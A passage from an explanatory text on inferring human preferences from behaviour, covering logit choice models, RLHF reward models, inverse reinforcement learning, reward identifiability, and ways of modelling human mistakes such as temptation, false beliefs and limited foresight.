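Another remedy is to let the coefficients (the weights on an option's characteristics) vary from person to person. This model, called mixed logit, averages the formula over the weights in the population. Suppose half the commuters are car lovers who drive nine times out of ten, and the other half are bus lovers who drive one time in ten, so half of all trips are by car. When the blue bus arrives, the formula predicts that car lovers will drive 9 times out of 11 and bus lovers 1 time in 19, which averages to 44%. The average falls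 only this far because most people who take the new bus were already taking the old one. If the two groups originally drove 99% and 1% of the time, the prediction would be 49%.

Mixed logit fixes the problem for the population but not for any individual in it, since each car lover's choices still follow the original formula. A mixture can also reproduce a cycle in majority preferences, which a single utility function with logit noise can't. For example, if a third of a café's customers rank tea above coffee above juice, a third rank coffee above juice above tea, and a third rank juice above tea above coffee, then two thirds prefer tea to coffee, two thirds prefer coffee to juice, and two thirds prefer juice to tea. Mixed logit still can't reproduce every pattern of choices. According to Indiana University's *Random Utility Models 2*, it satisfies regularity, meaning that a new option can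 never make an existing one more likely to be chosen.

Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, use an online wine retailer's records to estimate the weight each customer gives to a wine's attributes. They sort wines into categories by region, grape and price, and assume that a customer prefers a category they have bought from to one they have never bought from. A wine's utility to a customer is the sum of the customer's weights on its listed attributes, its general popularity, and some hidden characteristics inferred from customers with similar purchases.

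Customers can't choose wines they never came across, so the researchers also estimate how likely each category is to be noticed, and give more weight to comparisons between categories that customers rarely see. Their recommendations beat a list of the most popular wines, especially at predicting purchases of types the customer had not bought before. But the correction assumes a wine is equally visible to everyone, so it would not account for a shop that shows Bordeaux mainly to people who have already bought it.

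### Comparing a chatbot's answers

Developers of language models use the same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. The developers train a reward model to give each answer a number r, such that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

They then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. A later method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and calculates the difference in reward from the probabilities that the language model gives to the two answers. *Preferences and How to Learn Them* notes that economists had used the same trick since Hotz and Miller's work in 1993.

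Reward models pool the judgements of many people, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) studies what happens when something that influenced those judgements is missing from the model's inputs. Suppose 70% of the raters always prefer a short answer and 30% always prefer a long one. The reward model will give the short answer an advantage of 0.85, just as for Nora's comedies. None of the raters is unsure, but the fitted model is the same as for one person with a mild preference and a lot of noise.

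### From single choices to sequences

So far we have considered each choice on its own. But people often take an action because of what it leads to, so scoring each action separately will lead to wrong conclusions about what they want.

Suppose Nora has two evenings. On the first, she can watch a comedy or episode one of a documentary series. On the second, she can watch a comedy or, if she has seen episode one, episode two. She might watch episode one because she enjoys it or because she is looking forward to episode two.

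The standard way to describe such problems is a Markov decision process. It consists of

- a set of states, such as "second evening, episode one seen"
- a set of actions
- the probability of reaching each state after each action
- a reward R(s, a, s') for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s'
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The next state depends only on the current state and action. The value of an action, written Q*(s, a), is its immediate reward plus the discounted reward the person can expect by making the best choices from then on.

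Reinforcement learning starts from the rewards and looks for the best policy, and inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way. In the version that Ng and Russell set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the policy is optimal and the reward depends only on the state. Call the observed action in each state a₁, and let P_a be the table of probabilities of moving between states under action a. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

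(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix and R lists the reward of each state. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state for someone who keeps following the policy. So the condition requires that the observed action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added two criteria for choosing among the rewards that fit. They favoured rewards that make the observed action better than the next best by as much as possible, and they penalised large rewards, so that most states end up with a reward of zero. Linear programming solves the resulting problem quickly.

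Usually the observer has only some recorded journeys, not the expert's whole policy. The Gradient describes a method for this case that treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed. The algorithm looks for weights under which the expert does better than a set of other policies, works out the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set, and repeats.

### Maximum entropy

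Real drivers take wrong turns, and then there may be no sensible reward function under which everything they did was optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the logit formula to whole routes:

P(route) ∝ e^(θ·f(route))

The vector f(route) counts the route's features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and θ holds the weight of each one. They derived this model without assuming extreme-value noise. They required the model's routes to have the same average features as the drivers' routes, and of the many distributions that do this, they chose the one with the greatest entropy, which is the most spread out. This distribution adds no preference among routes beyond what matching the features requires.

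If real drivers turn left less often than the model predicts, the algorithm lowers the weight on left turns. It keeps adjusting the weights until the predicted and actual counts agree. There are too many routes to list, so the algorithm starts at the destination and works backwards, adding up e^(reward) over all routes from each junction to the destination. These sums give the probability of each turn. A second pass, forwards from the start, uses those probabilities to calculate the expected use of each road.

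The researchers tested this on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 states, but the model had only 22 features. The model was given the start and end of 7,403 unseen trips. On average, its most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a prediction of the fastest route. A model that applied the logit formula separately at each junction scored 77.3%, so learning the weights accounted for much of the improvement over the fastest-route prediction.

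Ziebart and colleagues prefer to compare whole routes because they think equally good routes should be equally likely. In their example, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. A model of the choice at each junction gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while their model gives each route a third. But if the two overlapping routes differ only by one block near the end, they are almost the same option, like a red bus and a blue bus, and 25% each seems more reasonable.

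The formula for routes is only approximate when actions have uncertain results. Brian Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, goes back to choosing one action at a time, with probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)). It defines Q as the expected value of

R(s, a, s') + γ · (1/β) ln Σ e^(βQ(s', a'))

where the sum runs over the actions a' available in the next state. The logarithm is the u* of the earlier derivation, and it measures how good it is to have those options tomorrow, noise included. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that this is the same model as the one economists call dynamic discrete choice, in which extreme-value noise affects each decision in a series.

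### A worked Bayesian example

Ng and Russell's method returns one reward function. Ramachandran and Amir argued in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that there is usually too little information to settle on one, so each candidate should be given a probability. They assumed that a person picks action a in state s with probability proportional to e^(βQ*(s, a)), and used Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each candidate. Q* assumes that every choice after the current one is optimal, so the modelled person can make a mistake now but doesn't expect to make any later.

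For Nora's two evenings, we set β = 1 and γ = 0.9 and consider only two candidate utility functions. In both, a comedy is worth 1 and episode one is worth 0. Episode two is worth 0 if she is a comedy fan and 3 if she is a series fan. Before seeing any of her choices, we give each candidate a probability of 50%.

On the first evening, Nora watches episode one. A comedy would have had a value of 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 whether she is a comedy fan or a series fan. If she is a comedy fan, episode one has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, since she would go back to comedies the next day, and she picks it with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. If she is a series fan, its value is 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and she picks it with probability 69%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is a series fan is now 0.69/(0.69 + 0.27), or about 72%.

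On the second evening, Nora watches episode two. A comedy fan would do this 27% of the time and a series fan 88% of the time, which raises the probability that she is a series fan to 89%. This suggests that she sat through an episode worth nothing to her for the sake of the next one, but a wrong choice of the discount factor γ would have distorted this inference.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

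We considered only two candidates. Once we allow any reward function, many others fit Nora's behaviour exactly as well.

Let Φ be any function that gives a number to each state, with zero for states where everything has ended. Now change the reward to

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It adds γΦ(s′) to the reward for entering a state s′ and subtracts Φ(s) for leaving a state s. The amount added for entering the next state exactly cancels the discounted amount subtracted for leaving it later, so only the Φ(s) subtracted for leaving the current state remains. That amount is the same for every action available in the state, so the choice between them stays the same.

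Suppose Nora really is a series fan, and let Φ be 2 for the state "second evening, episode one seen" and 0 for every other state.

| | Original reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy, episode one not seen | 1 | 1 |
| Episode one | 0 | 1.8 |
| Episode two | 3 | 1 |
| Comedy, after seeing episode one | 1 | −1 |

In the right-hand column, Nora enjoys episode one, thinks episode two is about as good as a comedy, and would hate to watch a comedy that evening. But episode one still has a value of 1.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.7, and episode two still has a value 2 higher than a comedy's. We could not tell the two columns apart however many evenings like these we observed.

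Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which differences between rewards can't be inferred from behaviour. If someone follows the Boltzmann formula and both β and the environment are known, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when shaping and one further change can turn one into the other. When an action can have several results, the further change raises the reward for some and lowers it for others, keeping the average the same. For example, a gambler's choice of bet depends only on each bet's average utility, so the choice can't show how that utility is divided between winning and losing. If β is unknown, multiplying every reward by a positive number and dividing β by the same number also leaves behaviour unchanged.

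Perfect behaviour is even less informative. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that an optimal policy determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal. If someone always takes the best action, we can't tell how much better it is than the alternatives. We can infer that gap from how often Nora slips, but only if her slips follow the formula.

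Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k unknown numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves the value of being in each state free. They prove that any choice of these values gives a reward function that fits the behaviour.

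If the only goal is to act well in the same environment, the ambiguity is harmless, because the same actions are best under every reward in the set. It matters when the environment changes. Suppose the service starts letting people watch episode two without episode one. We would predict that Nora picks episode two over a comedy 88% of the time if we carried over the numbers in the left-hand column, but only half the time if we used those in the right-hand column.

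Observing her in the new situation would therefore reveal which column is correct. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if the observer sees the same person in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, the reward can be determined up to a constant. An easier alternative is to add an assumption. If we assume that a comedy is worth 1 whatever Nora watched the night before, we can rule out the right-hand column. Ziebart and colleagues made a similar assumption with their 22 features, since a left turn carried the same penalty all over Pittsburgh. However, people do sometimes want to finish what they have started, and then the assumption would rule out the true reward.

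### Cheaper computation

Inverse reinforcement learning used to be slow because testing a candidate reward meant working out how a person with that reward would behave. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm moves through the possible rewards in small random steps, spending more time on the more probable ones. It saves some work by updating the current best policy only when a step makes another policy better, but it still has to solve a planning problem repeatedly.

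*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces ValueWalk, an algorithm that steps through the possible values of actions rather than possible rewards. Calculating values from rewards requires planning, but a reward can be recovered from values by doing little more than subtracting the discounted value of what follows from the value of the action. This makes each step so much simpler that the algorithm can also calculate which direction to move in. It handles larger problems than the 2007 method and was the first of this family to work with continuous states.

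*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* starts from a reward that always fits. If π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, the reward ln π(a | s) reproduces the behaviour under maximum causal entropy with β = 1. For Nora's original ten evenings, the reward is ln 0.7 for comedies and ln 0.3 for documentaries, a difference of 0.85, as before. For sequences, this reward describes a person who gets everything she wants from the current step, so Nora would be watching episode one purely for its own sake.

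Every other reward that fits is a reshaped version of this one. The researcher singles one out by adding an assumption, such as that doing nothing is worth zero, and the algorithm then solves a linear equation to find the matching Φ. Standard software can do both parts, using a classifier to predict the next action and a few regressions to solve the equation. In simulations, this method recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier neural-network method, and stayed accurate as the number of actions grew. The paper also proves that ln π is enough if the goal is only to compare policies in the same environment.

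A record of purchases can fail GARP, but this simple model can perfectly fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring, given a suitable reward function. Researchers therefore cannot use the data to show that the model is wrong unless they restrict the rewards or observe the person in more than one environment.

### One set of numbers for every observation

All these methods fit one set of numbers to the whole record, so they assume stable preferences. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the expert's policy doesn't change over time or depend on what happened earlier, which lets them multiply the probabilities of the separate actions. Ziebart and colleagues fitted a single set of weights to twelve weeks of driving by 25 drivers, at all hours of the day.

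Behaviour can change even when the reward does not. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that when a task has a fixed end, the policy may depend on how much time is left. For example, Nora has no reason to start a series for its second episode if her subscription ends before she can watch it, however much she would like that episode.

If the reward changes, the model treats the change as noise. Suppose Nora picks comedies 90% of the time in spring, when her advantage for comedies is 2.2, and 50% of the time in autumn, when it is zero. Over the whole period she picks them 70% of the time, and the fitted advantage is 0.85. The model describes someone with a mild, constant preference who often slips, which is wrong for both seasons. The same happens if her taste depends on the setting, unless the setting is an input to the model. The formula also doesn't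 allow for the service changing her tastes. The service's recommendations affect which options she can choose from, but the utilities stay fixed whatever it has shown her.

The fit does not show this, because the likelihood of Nora's ten evenings depends only on how many of each kind of film she chose, not on their order. If the seven comedies came first, an observer who suspected a change could fit the first seven evenings and the last three separately. But then each part would contain only one kind of film, so the best-fitting advantage would be infinite for comedies in the first part and for documentaries in the second.

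## How are human mistakes built into the model?

The logit formula treats mistakes as random slips with no tendency in any direction, but many real mistakes do have a direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who loses sleep over a deadline and then misses it. An observer who knows that people tend to underestimate how long their work will take (the planning fallacy) can infer that the student wanted to finish earlier. An observer who allows only for random noise can't rule out that the student overestimated the time needed and wanted to finish even later.

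Researchers usually handle such tendencies by adding them to the behavioural model as unknown parameters, which they estimate together with the preferences.

### Parameters for mistakes

Bayes' rule works as before, except that each candidate is now a combination of preferences and mistakes:

P(preferences, mistakes | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | preferences, mistakes) × P(preferences, mistakes)

To find the probability of one set of preferences, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that contain it.

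*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) catalogues possible mistakes by taking the equation a perfect planner would use to calculate the value of each action and altering one part at a time.

| Part of the calculation | Mistake | What the parameter sets |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Random slips | How often the person picks something worse |
| Chances of each result | Optimism, pessimism, or an illusion of control | How far the believed chances are from the real ones |
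| Reward for each step | Loss aversion | How much losses weigh compared with gains |
| Adding up rewards | Judging an experience by its best moment | How much later moments count |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness | How quickly later rewards lose value |

Most of these parameters have a value at which the mistake disappears. The observer therefore doesn't have to assume that a person is, for example, an optimist, because the value that means no optimism may fit the data better.

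### Temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents an early model of this kind. The simulated person has a utility function, beliefs about the world that may be false, some randomness in their choices, and possibly a habit of giving in to temptation.

The model represents temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the utility of something d steps away by 1 + kd. A larger k means more impatience. With k = 1 per day, a person prefers 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow, because the 110 counts as only 55. But they prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, because these count as about 3.4 and 3.2. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the 100. The discount factor γ used earlier never causes such a reversal, because it takes the same proportion off for every day of waiting.

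Suppose a diner with k = 1 per step values a doughnut at 5 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 12. The café is six steps away, and the route passes a doughnut shop after four. Another branch of the shop is three steps away in a different direction. At the start, the café is worth 12/7, or about 1.7, and a doughnut from the nearer branch is worth 5/4, or 1.25, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 5 and the café, two steps further on, is worth 12/3 = 4, so she stops and buys the doughnut.

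Evans and colleagues call such a person naive, because she doesn't foresee that she will give in. A sophisticated person with the same tastes does, so she takes a seven-step route that avoids the shop if there is one. By that route the café is worth 12/8 = 1.5, still more than the nearer doughnut.

The naive diner walked further than she needed to for the same doughnut, which an observer can't explain by assuming that she just wanted a doughnut or just wanted the café. If her choices have no noise and k is 1, the café must be worth more than 1.75 times as much as a doughnut, or she would have gone to the nearer branch, and less than 3 times as much, or she would have walked on. If k is 0.5, the range shrinks to between 1.6 and 2 times, and if k is below one sixth, no values fit. Her walk is therefore evidence about her impatience as well as her tastes, though very noisy choices could also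 explain it.

### False beliefs

Evans and colleagues also let the observer be unsure what the person knows. Suppose the longer route to the café passes a closed noodle shop. A woman who takes it to the café may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The more likely it is that she thought the shop was open, the stronger the evidence that she likes noodles.

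An observer who assumes that people know everything relevant can reach strange conclusions about what they want. In an essay on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who walks to a café that has already closed, who would seem to like walking, and someone who keeps forgetting a password, who would seem to enjoy resetting it. A person who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

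Raters' beliefs also affect the training of language models and robots. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) consider a rater who compares two routes for a self-driving car, a short one along a cliff and a longer one inland. The short route is better for a perfect driver but much worse for a clumsy one, so the rater's answer depends on how well they expect the car to drive. The researchers add this expectation to the choice formula by scoring each action according to what would follow if the car drove as the rater expects. In an experiment, they changed human raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities and found that this changed the preferences the raters gave.

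### Comparing the model with human judgement

Evans and colleagues had no record of what real diners wanted, so they tested their model against people's judgements about the diners. In one experiment, 120 participants saw either the naive or the sophisticated walk. The participants had already seen two walks that suggested the diner preferred the café, and they knew the diner was well informed. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the naive walk, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the sophisticated one.

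In a second experiment, participants weren't told what the diner knew or liked and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for the naive walk and 40 for the sophisticated one. For both walks, the participants and the model agreed on the three most likely explanations. They ranked false beliefs and plain preferences as more likely than temptation. The model did so because temptation explains the walks only if the utilities lie in a narrow range.

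The third experiment showed 50 people a woman choosing where to eat on three walks. She chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 59% that she preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought so. A model without temptation would infer that she preferred doughnuts and treat the café visit as noise. The margin of error on the 54% was 7 percentage points, so participants may have been evenly split, which weakens the support for the model. Agreement with human judgement also doesn't show that the model is correct, since people may share the same wrong ideas about why others act as they do.

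### Why Alice waits

In Steinhardt and Evans's main example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works or relaxes. Working lowers her utility by 1 unit and later earns her a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. Relaxing doesn't change her utility. Alice relaxes for eight days and does the task on the ninth. The observer knows how much utility Alice loses by working and has to infer R, which is how much she cares about finishing.

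One model assumes that Alice plans perfectly apart from an unknown amount of random noise. A second model also includes hyperbolic discounting, with an unknown discount rate k. After Alice has relaxed for six days, the noise-only model assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, which would mean that the task isn't worth doing for her. The model that includes discounting never assigns a high probability to this.

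A simplified calculation shows why the noise-only model leads to this conclusion. If R is 2.5, working today and working tomorrow are almost equally good for someone who doesn't discount, so a noisy planner would relax about half the time. The chance that she would relax six days in a row is about 1 in 64. If R is 0 and β is 3, she would relax about 95% of the time, and the chance of six days in a row is about 75%. An observer who initially thought the two cases equally likely would now be 98% sure that Alice doesn't care.

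Hyperbolic discounting could also explain the wait. Suppose that R is 2.5, k is 1, and the reward arrives the day after she does the work. Working today is then worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3, or about 0.33. So she puts it off, and she makes the same choice each morning until the ninth day. That is the last day she can work, and since 0.25 is better than nothing, she does. Any R between 2 and 3 produces exactly this record without noise. During the first eight days, someone who discounts this way behaves just like someone who doesn't care, so the observer can't tell which of them Alice is by watching her relax for more of those days.

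The two models also treat the ninth day differently. A perfect planner would do the task on the first day or never, so the noise-only model can explain a last-minute finish only if Alice's choices are very noisy. Such choices contain almost no information about R, so the estimate jumps back to roughly its value before the first day. An assistant using this model would have been sure on day six that it could drop the task from Alice's calendar, but by day nine it would not have known whether she cared about the task.

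### When mistakes are informative

Chan and colleagues found that a person who makes mistakes is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, provided that the observer has the right model of those mistakes.

One study simulated people with each kind of mistake in small random environments with 64 candidate rewards, and calculated how much probability an observer with the correct model of the person would give to the true reward. For every kind of mistake except loss aversion, the observer learned more in at least one setting than it did from a rational person, and it learned the most from optimistic people.

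Rational people with different preferences may all do the same thing. In one environment, a rational person always walks around a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, whether or not the smaller one is worth anything to her. A short-sighted person takes the smaller, closer reward only if it is worth something to her, so her choice reveals whether she values it.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a car has to merge into another lane. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever speed they preferred, so watching them removed almost none of the observer's uncertainty about which of four candidate rewards they had. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, and this difference removed about half of the uncertainty. Chan and colleagues suggest training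 people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task for a robot.

The benefit depends on knowing which mistakes people make. When Chan and colleagues assumed ordinary Boltzmann noise instead of the true bias, the observer's inferences could be worse than its guess before seeing any behaviour. In many cases the observer only had to identify the right kind of mistake, even if it got the strength wrong. But the people were all simulated, and each had only one bias.

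### Models of limited attention and planning

A person may also choose badly because they stop thinking too soon. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2024) models people as running a step-by-step planning algorithm that they may cut short. The observer infers each person's goals and how long they ran the algorithm. On walking routes, spoken or written messages, and chess moves, this method matched or beat Boltzmann models, and the inferred thinking times correlated with players' skill.

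*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who don't notice everything on the road. A driver first chooses which objects to pay attention to, weighing the benefit to the plan against the effort of tracking each object. Habit can bias this choice. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to ignore ice. The driver then plans perfectly, but as if the road contained only the objects they noticed.

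The researchers simulated 1,000 such drivers in a simple grid world and tried to infer each driver's habits from 125 drives. They estimated tendencies to notice or ignore ice and traffic cones fairly well, but had more trouble with parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that even drivers with a habit of ignoring parked cars usually pay attention to them, so the habit rarely affects what they do.

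They also tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver who ignores ice by assuming the driver likes it. They fitted a bonus for driving on ice, along with noise and a discount factor. The simulated driver had used two icy patches about equally, but the fitted driver mostly used only the first and sometimes never reached the goal. Changing the reward function therefore can't always make up for a wrong model of the person.

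The method also recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each, in a more realistic simulator with ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. But the researchers assumed they knew the reward function, so they inferred the drivers' biases but not their preferences. They haven't yet tested the method on human drivers.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models the behaviour of 52 people who crossed a simulated road on foot and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. The model contains several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead. For the pedestrians, the distances were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. Another part of the model estimates how much weight to give each planner in each situation, so a pedestrian may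 look further ahead on the pavement than in front of a car.

On new episodes, the model's most probable action matched the participant's 64.7% of the time for pedestrians and 71.8% for drivers. A standard method that assumes people plan to the end of the task scored 54.9% and 62.9%. A version of the model that kept the mix of planners fixed within each episode scored 61.7% and 67.5%, so much of the gain did not depend on letting foresight vary during an episode.

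A program that imitated the participants, without inferring any reward, did better still, at 68.9% and 79.4%. This doesn't make it a better guide to what people want. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly, and one that includes the goal could easily score lower if it makes a few small errors elsewhere.

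Kim and colleagues also tested whether the inferred foresight was related to anything outside the game. Pedestrians with higher anxiety scores varied their foresight less, but the correlation was weak (−0.30) and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how well people played. On the highway, more impulsive drivers changed their foresight more near another car. That measure varied a lot between training runs of the same model, so it is too early to treat it as a psychological trait.

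### Biased ratings

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) deals with mistakes by people who rate a chatbot's answers. One example is the Linda problem, a classic psychology test. After reading that Linda is outspoken and concerned about discrimination, most people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reward model trained on such ratings learns to favour the wrong answer.

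Their method keeps the usual formula for comparing two answers but gives every comparison its own β. A second language model estimates the probability D that a bias explains the rater's choice, and then

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around that level (this is not the k in hyperbolic discounting). A comparison with a β close to zero counts as almost pure noise and has little influence on the reward model. D depends on the answer the rater chose, so if a rater gets the Linda problem right, the comparison keeps its full weight.

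To test this, the researchers built training data in which biased answers won three comparisons out of four. A language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training on these data, about 1.7% of the time after training with β fixed at 1, and 67.6% of the time after training with the adjusted β.

The method works only where the second model can recognise the bias. Compared with the fixed-β version, correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the second model detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four types where it did little better than guessing. The researchers also generated the biased ratings artificially, from questions with a known correct answer. Many of the comparisons that chatbot developers collect, such as which of two poems is better, have no correct answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that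 letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks being paternalistic. They defend it by saying they do so only where psychologists have long shown that people choose less rationally.

### People who are still learning what they like

The methods so far assume that people already know their own preferences. Someone who has just joined a streaming service may need to try a few genres before she finds out that she likes thrillers, so her early choices can be poor evidence of her tastes.

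The way a person's choices change as they learn can be good evidence of their preferences. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) describes a person with two possible actions, each of which leads to an apple or a banana. If the outcome is random whichever action they take, and they know this, they have no reason to favour either action, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. But if they don't know it, and they repeat an action that gave them an apple, they probably like apples.

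An observer who ignores the learning does badly at inferring the reward. Giles and Chan simulated a learner in a grid world with 25 candidate rewards, and an observer who assumed that the learner's policy never changed. After 181 attempts, the observer gave the true reward a probability barely above the 4% it had at the start. Observers who modelled the learning but got its details wrong usually did much better. These results are a good reason to let people practise a task before recording their demonstrations, as researchers often do.

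How much an observer can find out about a person's preferences depends on how the person learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves results for two kinds of learner. In both cases, the learner sees the reward after each choice, while the observer sees only the choices.

The first kind of learner has an average regret that falls to zero. Regret is the reward lost by not taking the best available option each time, so this person eventually chooses almost as well as possible. The observer can identify good options by always guessing that the learner's latest choice is the best one. An observer who acts on these guesses loses at each step what the learner lost one step earlier, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret is at most 1 more than the learner's.

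The observer can't learn the rest of the reward function. A learner who picks thrillers every evening from the start has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. She also has no regret if she likes all genres equally. Her choices are identical in the two cases, so no method can tell them apart, however long the observer watches. This matters if the service runs out of thrillers and has to suggest something else.

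The second kind of learner follows the Boltzmann formula, using her current estimate of how much she likes each option, and these estimates approach the truth. She never stops picking the worse options, and she picks each one at a rate that depends on how much she likes it. The observer counts how often she has chosen each option and converts the shares into rewards, as for Nora's ten evenings:

R(a) = (1/β) · (ln p(a) − average of ln p over all options) + constant

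These estimates contain two errors. The shares the observer counts differ from the learner's real probabilities because of chance, and her early choices reflect mistaken ideas about her own tastes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that both errors shrink as she makes more choices. If the learner's own average error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of choices, so does the observer's, apart from a small logarithmic factor. Their guarantee is weaker when she rarely chooses some options, since a small error in a small share makes a large difference to its logarithm. It also requires the observer to know β.

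### What the models hold fixed

In all these models, behaviour can change while the reward function stays the same. The new viewer liked thrillers before she found out that she did, and the diner at the doughnut shop values the café exactly as much as she did when she set out. The models still assume that preferences are stable, and they explain changes in behaviour by impatience, ignorance or learning.

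The modeller has to decide in advance whether a reversal is a mistake or a new preference. Evans and colleagues take the diner's undiscounted utilities as her real preferences, so buying the doughnut counts as a mistake. Another modeller could say that she wanted the café at the start and a doughnut when she smelled one, and that she got what she wanted. Both descriptions fit her walk, so we can't choose between them from her behaviour alone. The word "bias" doesn't help much, because it can refer to mathematical objects of very different types, as the Alignment Forum post *What are biases anyway* points out.

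The same decision arises when behaviour differs between settings. Kim and colleagues assume that a pedestrian's planners all share one reward function. If people behave differently near cars in a way that the shared reward can't explain, the model can only represent the difference as a change in how far ahead they look.

The parameters that describe mistakes may not be stable either. *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time* (Wiegand, 2026) measured the same people repeatedly in a series of experiments and found systematic changes in how each person discounted the future. A discount rate k fitted to Alice's behaviour in March may be wrong by June, and a model that holds k fixed could wrongly attribute the difference to a change in how much she cares about her work.

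Finally, these models assume that the observer only watches. If an assistant reminded Alice about her paper every morning, she might finish it on the second day because the reminders made her care more about it, or because she wanted the irritating reminders to stop. The model has no parameter for either effect, so an observer using it would conclude that she had cared about the paper all along.

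## Can preferences and mistakes both be learned from behaviour alone?

An observer cannot learn both a person's preferences and their mistakes from behaviour without further assumptions, however much behaviour the observer sees. Learning both would be convenient because researchers would not need to list the mistakes in advance. The models of temptation, false beliefs and short-sightedness each start from a mistake researchers already knew about, but people make many others.

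### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano posed a version of the problem without the practical difficulties. The observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable account of what the person wants, even an approximate one. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem", since real observers have far less information and computing power, but thinks it remains wide open. The problem is hard even when the person is making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

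Nora's table would list the film she would pick from every possible front page, after every kind of day and every history of viewing. It would answer many questions that her ten evenings didn't, such as whether she chooses documentaries when she is rested. It would also show whether her choices are stable in each of the three senses, because it would include what she would choose in ten years' time, when the same film has a different poster, and after the service has spent a month promoting documentaries. But if the poster changes her choice, the table doesn't show which choice was the mistake.

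The table already predicts everything Nora does, so better prediction can't separate her preferences from her mistakes. To do more than imitate her, a machine must know which entries in the table to depart from, which is why Christiano calls the model of mistakes "the main affair". He doubts that writing one would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. Asking what the brain is optimising doesn't help much either, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their preferences.

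### Planners and rewards

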